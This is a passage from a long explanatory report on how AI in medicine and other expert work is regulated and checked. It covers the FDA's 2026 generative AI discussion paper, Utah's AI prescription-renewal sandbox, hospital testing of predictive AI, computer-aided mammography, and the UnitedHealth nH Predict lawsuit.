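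The fourth condition relies on doctors to catch errors, but the CORA study showed that a doctor can have the sources available and still accept a wrong answer.

General chatbots also avoid FDA review, because the agency goes by a product's intended use and chatbot makers do not sell them as diagnostic tools. Millions of people can therefore ask a chatbot about their symptoms although no regulator has tested its advice, while IDx-DR needed a trial for one disease. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that health advice from commercial chatbots is one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI.

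According to the same report, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and its parent department says none of them is generative. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a product from the company UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a supervised use of a language model. The product talks with the patient but follows a fixed medical protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative device.

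### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. In a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency explained that testers normally try a representative sample of a program's inputs and outputs. Users can ask a generative system almost anything, so the range may be too large to sample in practice.

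The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, through directing a person's action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

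Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the FDA would rate a product's risk by how specific and personal its advice is, however it is worded, so a developer could not lower the rating just by adding "talk to your doctor". A long conversation could drift from giving information to giving instructions. The FDA would also count unnecessary referrals to emergency care as errors, because they waste resources, alarm patients and eventually make people ignore the warnings.

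### A competency test

The FDA is considering a pre-sale test for these systems, modelled on how doctors are trained and examined. Medical schools test a sample of students' knowledge and skills, rather than every case they could meet, and then have them work under supervision. The FDA would similarly begin with a benchmark test of ten elements in four groups.

| Group | Some of what the test would check |
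|---|---|
| Safety (3 elements) | Does the device recognise emergencies, stay within its role and admit uncertainty? |
| Clinical proficiency (4) | Does it follow current guidelines, ask the right questions, calculate doses correctly and explain itself clearly? |
| Generalisability (2) | Does it give consistent answers when users rephrase a question, and work equally well for different groups of patients? |
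| Agentic ability (1) | Does it notice when a tool fails, and get a person's approval before taking an irreversible step? |

The developer would test the finished product, because its instructions and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves. The developer would also set the pass marks in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the product's developer and the model's developer. A language model could be a grader if it met the same requirement.

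*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by Bakul Patel, a regulatory executive at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard for clinician-style oversight. Google has an interest in how the FDA regulates such tools, though this does not make the argument wrong.

An exam is a useful test of a medical student partly because those who pass tend to have other abilities it does not measure, such as noticing that a patient is confused. A model may pass without those abilities. In the Oxford study, a chatbot's exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using it.

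The second stage, which the FDA calls clinical confirmation, is therefore likely to be more informative. The FDA lists five methods, roughly in order of rigour:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it on current patients, but hide its output from the people treating them.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases.
5. Conduct a study in which it affects real patients' care.

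Low-risk devices might need only the first or second. However, a hidden test cannot show how clinicians react to the output, so it is poor evidence about a device meant for supervised use.

The FDA must also choose a human baseline. DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes two options, the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the median clinician, who is better than half of the profession. A few very bad doctors would barely affect the median, which makes it a better standard than the average. But half of all doctors would still do better than a device that only matched it. For supervised devices, the FDA might compare results for the clinician and the device together.

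The FDA's discussion paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed several years later.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

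The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. Developers could repeat the benchmark test at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for falling performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted, and developers can pay for it out of sales. Innolitics earns its money by helping companies get devices approved, but its argument has some merit. Even a good trial is too small to detect very rare errors, and an update to the device can make the trial's results obsolete.

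The cost is that monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. Suppose reviewers check a random share s of outputs and recognise a serious error with probability d. On average,

serious errors up to and including the first one found = 1 ÷ (s × d)

If reviewers check 1% of outputs and recognise 80% of the serious errors they see, about 125 serious errors will have occurred, on average, by the time they find the first. If they check 10%, the number falls to about 12 or 13. The error rate affects only how long the errors take to accumulate. Complaints may reveal a fault sooner, and reviewers can concentrate on the riskiest outputs. But relying on these checks is much easier to justify for an eye test that the patient will repeat in a year than for a stroke treatment.

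The FDA asks whether other AI systems could help monitor an AI device. This would let reviewers check every output, but language models tend to share errors, so the monitor might miss the mistakes the device makes.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot makes this kind of trade. It exempts companies from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive names Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, as a participant. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that FDA guidance already permits such a trade for some devices outside the pilot, but says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it.

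Monitoring is harder when a device runs on another company's model. The model's developer could change it without telling the device's developer, who may also not know what data it was trained on. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it confidential files describing a model's training, known failures and planned updates. Device developers could then refer to these files in their applications without seeing them. Submitting a file would not mean the model was approved for medical use, and the device's developer would still have to prove that the finished product was safe. Model developers have little incentive to disclose this information, so it is uncertain whether many would.

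### What doctors, hospitals and companies asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Much of the disagreement is about who should keep a device safe.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. They argue that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it. That is true of the model itself, but a developer cannot easily see how a particular hospital's staff use a device or whether they ignore its warnings. Owens would have vendors keep their products reliable and hospitals vet the tools and use them responsibly, though she says that in her experience vendors do not always do their part.

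The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, wants oversight that depends on risk and leaves room for innovation. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* describes its policy that an AI system cannot hold a doctor's licence. In December 2025, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to set risk-based standards for how vendors measure a device's performance after a hospital starts using it.

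Device makers have been more satisfied with the present rules. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that their trade group, AdvaMed, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures. In another consultation before the 2026 paper, AdvaMed opposed new monitoring requirements that duplicated existing ones, according to Healthcare Dive.

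The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, model developers and healthcare systems, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warns that if a small change in a device's description led to much heavier requirements, companies would design products to fit the categories instead of reducing the danger. It also objects to the word "competency", which could imply that a device has general medical ability, and asks for tests of specific tasks under defined conditions. That request fits the evidence that a model can be very good at one medical task and poor at another. The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether software is a device at all before assessing its risk, which would preserve the exclusion for decision support.

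### Doubts about the FDA's authority

The FDA may lack the legal power to do some of what it suggests. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency declines to address whether its ideas fit its existing authority. Lenz thinks the suggested tests before sale probably fit, but the suggested monitoring may require new powers. Present rules require developers to recheck a device when they change its design, but a generative system's performance can decline without a design change.

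Some legal experts also question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. A program that prescribes by itself seems to need permission from both, though a state can waive its own rules, as Utah did for its trial of AI prescription renewals. At an FDA advisory meeting reported by RAPS, some members wondered whether the agency should be involved, and whether responsibility should lie with manufacturers or health systems. But a hospital with few specialists may be unable to test a complicated AI system, and hundreds of hospitals testing the same product separately would waste a lot of effort.

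### Cars, solicitors and the European Union

American carmakers do not need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator NHTSA tests some models, investigates defects and can order recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but include no test of how well a computer drives. Some states add their own checks, such as the permits California requires before a company runs driverless taxis. Because federal approval isn't required, a developer can start operating much sooner, but the public depends more on the developer's own safety case.

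In England, the legal profession regulates the firm that provides a service. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield, which it described as the first law firm to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, where claims are normally worth up to £10,000. It sends reminder letters and can prepare court documents. The SRA asked how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, but did not announce a required level of accuracy.

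Instead, the SRA relied on limits to what Garfield's system can do and on people being accountable for it. The system does not propose case law, which removes the most notorious source of invented citations, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for its work, and the firm must carry insurance. One of the firm's founders, a solicitor, planned to check every output at first and later only a sample. These safeguards suit small debts, where most mistakes cost a limited amount of money. They would be weak grounds for approving a system that advised on prison sentences or child custody.

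The European Union regulates AI according to its use. Its AI Act of 2024 classes some systems as high-risk, including those that set health insurance prices, prioritise emergency patients or help judges apply the law, as well as AI in many medical devices. Developers must manage risks, document their data and tests, keep records of the system's operation, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, for which the Act sets no figure. Lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

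| Arrangement | Who permits use | Main evidence beforehand | Who can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the US | The FDA | Tests of the device | The FDA |
| Cars in the US | The carmaker, plus some states for driverless cars | The carmaker's own tests | NHTSA, and states that issue permits |
| Law firms in England | The SRA | The firm's procedures and named solicitors | The SRA |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The developer for most listed uses, an independent body for many medical devices | Documented tests and risk management | National authorities |

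### Withdrawing permission

IDx had to show that its system worked before it could sell it, but a regulator that wants to remove a product already on sale usually has to show that something is wrong with it. The FDA can order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death. NHTSA needs evidence of a safety defect or a breach of its standards to order one. Companies start most recalls themselves, sometimes under pressure from the regulator, as Waymo did over school buses.

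A permit is easier to withdraw than to grant. In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which then dragged her about 20 feet. Within weeks California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The state did not have to wait for enough crashes to calculate a reliable crash rate. In England the SRA can also revoke a firm's authorisation. In the EU, national authorities can order a high-risk system off the market if it presents a risk, even when it complies with the AI Act.

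All of these powers depend on someone noticing the harm. American device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and hospitals have reporting duties too. But a case of retinopathy that IDx-DR missed may go unnoticed for years, and a doctor who approved an AI system's bad advice may record the error as an ordinary medical mistake. University researchers, rather than a regulator, exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model. The FDA has asked how it should divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians and institutions, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

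A regulator could avoid some arguments by deciding, when it approves a device, how many errors would lead to suspension. Suppose it tolerates one serious error per 1,000 outputs, and independent clinicians review a random 3,000 outputs each year. If the device is exactly at the limit, they should find about three errors. The regulator might suspend it at seven or more, which would happen by chance in only about 3% of years. But with that threshold, it would suspend a device with double the tolerated error rate in just 39% of years, and one with triple the rate in 79%. With a threshold of five, it would suspend a device with double the rate in 71% of years, but also a device at the limit in about 18%.

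## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients ask a chatbot run by the company Doctronic to renew a prescription from a licensed professional. If the chatbot finds no problem, it can recommend a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. A doctor checks every renewal at first, but the plan is to remove that check in stages.

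### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, a programme that temporarily suspends some rules for a company under agreed conditions and reporting requirements. Each agreement must also be signed by the agency that regulates the field, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* names two earlier participants, a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps to diagnose dental conditions.

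The state will not punish a company in the sandbox for breaking specified rules as long as the company keeps to its agreement, a protection called a safe harbour. Utah's law also lets the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy offer reduced fines and time to correct a breach before any penalty. Doctronic's terms are in the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. For 12 months, the Division will not act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a medical licence. The agreement also relaxes some rules for online medical care, such as the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

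A doctor's name still appears on each renewal, but the Division will not discipline that doctor for relying on the AI without ever dealing with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different impression, stating that named professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are unchanged. Patients keep their right to sue, but the doctor has much less reason to fear losing a licence.

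### How a renewal works

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle.
2. The program checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor.
3. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
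4. The program recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The original list had about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, blood pressure tablets, birth control and blood thinners. It excludes injections and controlled substances, such as opioids. The program cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The state later made a similar agreement with Legion Health for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Legion's program cannot renew antipsychotics, and it must refer patients who are pregnant or show signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. A comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives Legion's thresholds for moving from one phase to the next.

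| Doctor's review | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription reaches a pharmacy | First 250 patients, no minimum agreement rate | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement |
| Afterwards, for every case | Next 1,000 patients, no minimum agreement rate | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement |
| Afterwards, for a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

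Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with its AI, but the signed agreement sets no minimum rate. The Office has since changed the rule for leaving the first phase. Each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions, and the Office must still approve the move. This is an improvement because under the old rule, if 2% of requests had been for blood thinners, the program could have started renewing them without prior review after doctors had checked about five.

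### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's referrals too cautious. For every 100 requests, these rates give roughly the following numbers.

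| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| Refer to a doctor | 19 | 9 (thought it too cautious) |

The doctor and the AI therefore agreed about 85% of the time. The nine unnecessary referrals took up some of the patients' time, but the six disputed renewals could have put patients at risk if no doctor had been checking.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the Office has started an independent review. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one doctor approved the renewal 97% of the time. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 97% figure and calls the results very reasonable. But the second review could only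 raise the approval rate, because it excluded renewals the first doctor had approved. If second doctors had also looked at the 91% of renewals that first doctors approved, and questioned 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only 86% of the AI's recommendations (0.91 × 0.95).

The reviewers also relied on what the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a stomach ulcer and the patient didn't mention it, the doctor could agree with a dangerous renewal, and this would count as a success in the results.

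When the trial began, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study by the company's scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, which are a different task from renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of them, so in at least 18% the plans matched even though the leading diagnoses differed. Many minor illnesses need the same treatment, which makes a matching plan a fairly easy test to pass. The 91% figure is better evidence for this trial because it comes from renewals.

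### What the thresholds prove

To pass the first stage, Legion can have at most four disagreements with doctors in its first 250 requests. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing. The next stage is stricter, allowing at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. A system with a long-run rate of 2% would pass less than 1% of the time. A system that passes with nine disagreements could still have a long-run rate of up to about 1.6%.

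Legion's thresholds are therefore a reasonable test of whether doctors agree with the AI. If the two companies count agreement the same way, Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall below the first threshold.

Meeting the thresholds would show much less about serious harm. By the rule of three, 1,250 cases without any serious harm would rule out only rates above about 1 in 400. At that rate, a program that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would seriously harm 250 people. Even 1,250 is generous, because in the first 250 cases a doctor can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the patient, and because some harms take months to appear.

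If doctors check 5% of renewals in the sampling phase and recognise 80% of the serious errors they see, about 25 serious errors will have occurred, on average, by the time they find one.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the trial immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had heard about the agreement only after the program was live. They also argued that every refill needs a fresh look at the dose, side effects and other drugs, and that without one patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take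 over your prescriptions?*).

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the trial was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

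The reply is fairly convincing about the risk in April, though it depends on reviewers catching the AI's mistakes. It addresses the board's main concern less well, because the plan was to stop checking each renewal in advance. But suspending the trial would have stopped the state from collecting evidence while patients had the most protection.

The two sides also used different standards. The board described what a careful doctor should do, while the Office compares the program with a common practice, in which a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. A program could match that practice and still fall well short of the board's standard.

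The board did gain some influence. It now has a working group that meets the Office regularly, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a sedative used in headache tablets).

### Access to care and missing records

In support of the trial, Doctronic argues that people become ill when they can't get their medicines. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. But his 30% includes people who cannot afford the medicine, and a quicker renewal does not help them.

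The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a case more specific to Utah, where about 22% of adults have no regular primary care provider and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The state also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval, usually for up to 30 days.

The memorandum, dated 6 May, was mainly about whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing. The Office admitted that such information matters most in long-term treatment, and that a pharmacist may know the patient. It still recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse why. It argued that a strict requirement could exclude the people who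 most need the service.

The Office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most, but the same memorandum shows that records matter for some of the drugs that stayed on the list. It proposes that patients on any of three blood thinners and related drugs should see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

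Nobody yet knows how much the trial improves access. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. The memorandum adds that people opt in to the service, and that how they differ from other patients is unknown. If most users already have a doctor, the trial will show that the service is convenient but not that it helps people who would otherwise go without treatment.

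### Liability and security

In its terms of service, Doctronic said it could not be held liable for malpractice and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Office asked the company to remove the malpractice clause and to stop applying the other two clauses to renewals. The Office now says that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and that each company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. Self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay claims.

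In a commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. The Office's later statements answer part of this criticism, but a patient would still have to prove in court that the renewal caused the injury.

An outside company also tried to make the system misbehave, a method known as red teaming, and found possible weaknesses against deliberate attack. The Office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users much less likely and that fixed blocks prevent the program from dispensing controlled substances. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents in the first three months, but a doctor approved every renewal in that period.

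### The FDA's position

Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states, but Perrone reports that some experts think it falls under the FDA. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, but it has indicated it will take a hands-off approach. Its August discussion paper did not settle the question of jurisdiction.

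Utah's agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. This lets the state say that it isn't interfering with the FDA, but nobody has ruled on whether the FDA should have reviewed the product first.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, supports AI prescribing in principle but wants national standards similar to those for licensing doctors. He told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch and that it was mostly taking the company's word. Doctronic could have provided some of that data by running its program on past refill requests and comparing its answers with the doctors' decisions, which would not have affected any patient.

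Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, attributes the opposition mainly to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, and Doctronic has an interest in taking it over, but neither interest is evidence of whether it is safe to renew a prescription without a medical record.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Doctronic's trial was still in its first phase in August. Its 12 months ended in October 2026 unless the state granted an extension, and the Office's published answers from that month do not record one.

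Mello had also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes or expands an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its list, and its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. That might prevent some of the nine unnecessary referrals in every 100 requests, but it could also prevent some of the 19 that doctors thought were right, and results from the old settings would not show how many.

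The sandbox has also grown. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three new trials, for first acne prescriptions, more prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two Utah health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined.

The acne trial, by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug. The state limits the trial to low-risk skin treatments for adults whose acne is not severe. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that requires it to block the prescription or hand the case to a person.

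The Office says it requires more evidence as the risk rises, yet 95% is lower than Legion's threshold for renewals. The second doctor and the rule on hard stops partly make up for this. But only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test that rule. If 30 of the first 300 patients should trigger one, and the system catches all 30, it could still miss almost one in ten such patients in the long run.

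## How buyers decide, and how commercial pressure affects them

Most AI systems that do expert work don't have a regulator's approval, so the buyer decides how reliable they need to be. A hospital can buy a program that predicts which patients will get worse, an insurer can buy one that estimates how long someone needs nursing care, and a law firm can buy one that drafts contracts, often without any outside check.

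A buyer who pays only part of the cost of errors has a reason to accept more of them. Suppose a system saves $10 per case and a serious error does $5,000 of harm. An organisation that paid for all the harm would break even at one serious error per 500 cases. If patients bore 90% of the cost, the organisation would break even at one per 50. In general,

break-even error rate = saving per case ÷ (cost of an error × share of that cost the buyer pays)

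The buyer's share depends partly on the law and on contracts that limit damages. Many buyers hold themselves to a stricter standard than the formula implies, but the formula shows the direction of the financial incentive.

### How hospitals test a system

A careful hospital tests a program on its own past patients, then on current patients with the output hidden from staff, and finally in a limited trial in which staff see the output. The hospital should choose its pass marks before it sees any results, because it is tempting to lower them for a product that managers already want.

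Small hospitals may have too few patients to measure a program's sensitivity well. If a program detects 90 of 100 ill patients, its true sensitivity could be from about 83% to 94%. For a disease that affects one patient in 100, even that rough estimate requires the records of about 10,000 people.

The best evidence on how many hospitals test their predictive AI comes from a federal survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI, meaning programs that classify patients or give them a risk score. The hospitals that used it reported the following checks.

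| Check | All or most models | At least some models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 58% | 79% |

Another 15% did not know whether their hospital had checked accuracy, although the survey went to the person who knew most about its computer systems. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and those that test their models may have been more willing to answer. The figures also don't show how thorough the tests were or whether a hospital ever rejected a product because of its test results.

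A separate analysis of the 2023 survey, reported in the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief*, sounds more pessimistic. It found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The federal figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models that year are almost the same (63% and 44%), so the two analyses probably differ mainly in how they count hospitals that checked only a few. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test. Paige Nong, who led the study, says many others buy off-the-shelf products that may not suit their patients.

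Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models* reports that hospitals were also less likely to test billing or outpatient follow-up programs than programs for inpatients. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly consider administrative tools low-risk. Chang and colleagues found that billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive AI, rising in one year from 36% to 61% of the hospitals that had the technology. Their figures do not cover generative AI, which 31.5% of hospitals had built into their records systems in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

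### Payment for using a tool

Payment can spread a tool before anyone knows whether it helps, as happened with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65, began to pay extra for using it and raised the payment in 2002. The share of Medicare's screening mammograms read with the software rose from 39% in 2004 to 74% in 2008.

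Some early evidence supported the software. In a 2001 study of 12,860 mammograms by Freer and Ulissey, it raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49. But the radiologists read each image without the software and then looked again with it. That design measures what the software adds, but cannot show whether radiologists read less carefully when they know it will check their work.

Two much larger studies measured performance in ordinary use. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it.

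| | Fenton, before | Fenton, after | Lehman, without | Lehman, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, but the fall in specificity was not. The fall in specificity meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by almost 20%. Lehman's study covered later years and digital images and still found no benefit, which weakens the possible defence that the seven facilities in Fenton's study were still learning to use the software. Among the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study who read mammograms with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it.

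Neither study randomised women, but a large benefit would probably have appeared in at least one of them. Lehman and colleagues put the cost of the software at more than $400 million a year. Digital mammography was spreading in the same period and made the software easier to add, so payment may not explain all of the software's growth. But Medicare paid for each use whether or not the software improved the reading, so clinics had little reason to check. These results do not apply to the newer AI in the MASAI trial.

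### Savings: UnitedHealth's nH Predict

An insurer can save money when an AI system recommends less care. The AI system nH Predict compares a patient who has left hospital with similar past patients and estimates how much further care the patient will need. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth, a large American insurer that sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to ordinary Medicare.

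UnitedHealth members and the families of members who died are suing the company in a case that began in November 2023. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care, and required staff to follow the tool's estimates or risk dismissal. They also allege that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

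The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern a promise in UnitedHealth's documents that doctors and clinical staff make its decisions. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

News reports and online posts often cite a "90% error rate" for the tool. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, traces this figure to the lawsuit, where it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, patients would contest 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the tool's real error rate is unknown.

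Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If that is right, staff had almost no room to correct the tool's mistakes, even though they were nominally in charge.

In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents before a trial. They cover projected savings, the performance targets and pay of care coordinators, and its AI review board's oversight of nH Predict. The company can keep the source code private. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began to use naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the allegations, but the company may have made other changes that raised the rate.

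The members also want compensation for their premiums. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) argues that members paid for a review process they did not get. In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law's list of filings up to 18 September includes several later scheduling orders. The list includes no ruling on whether the allegations are true.

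### Savings: Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026, it began requiring approval for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

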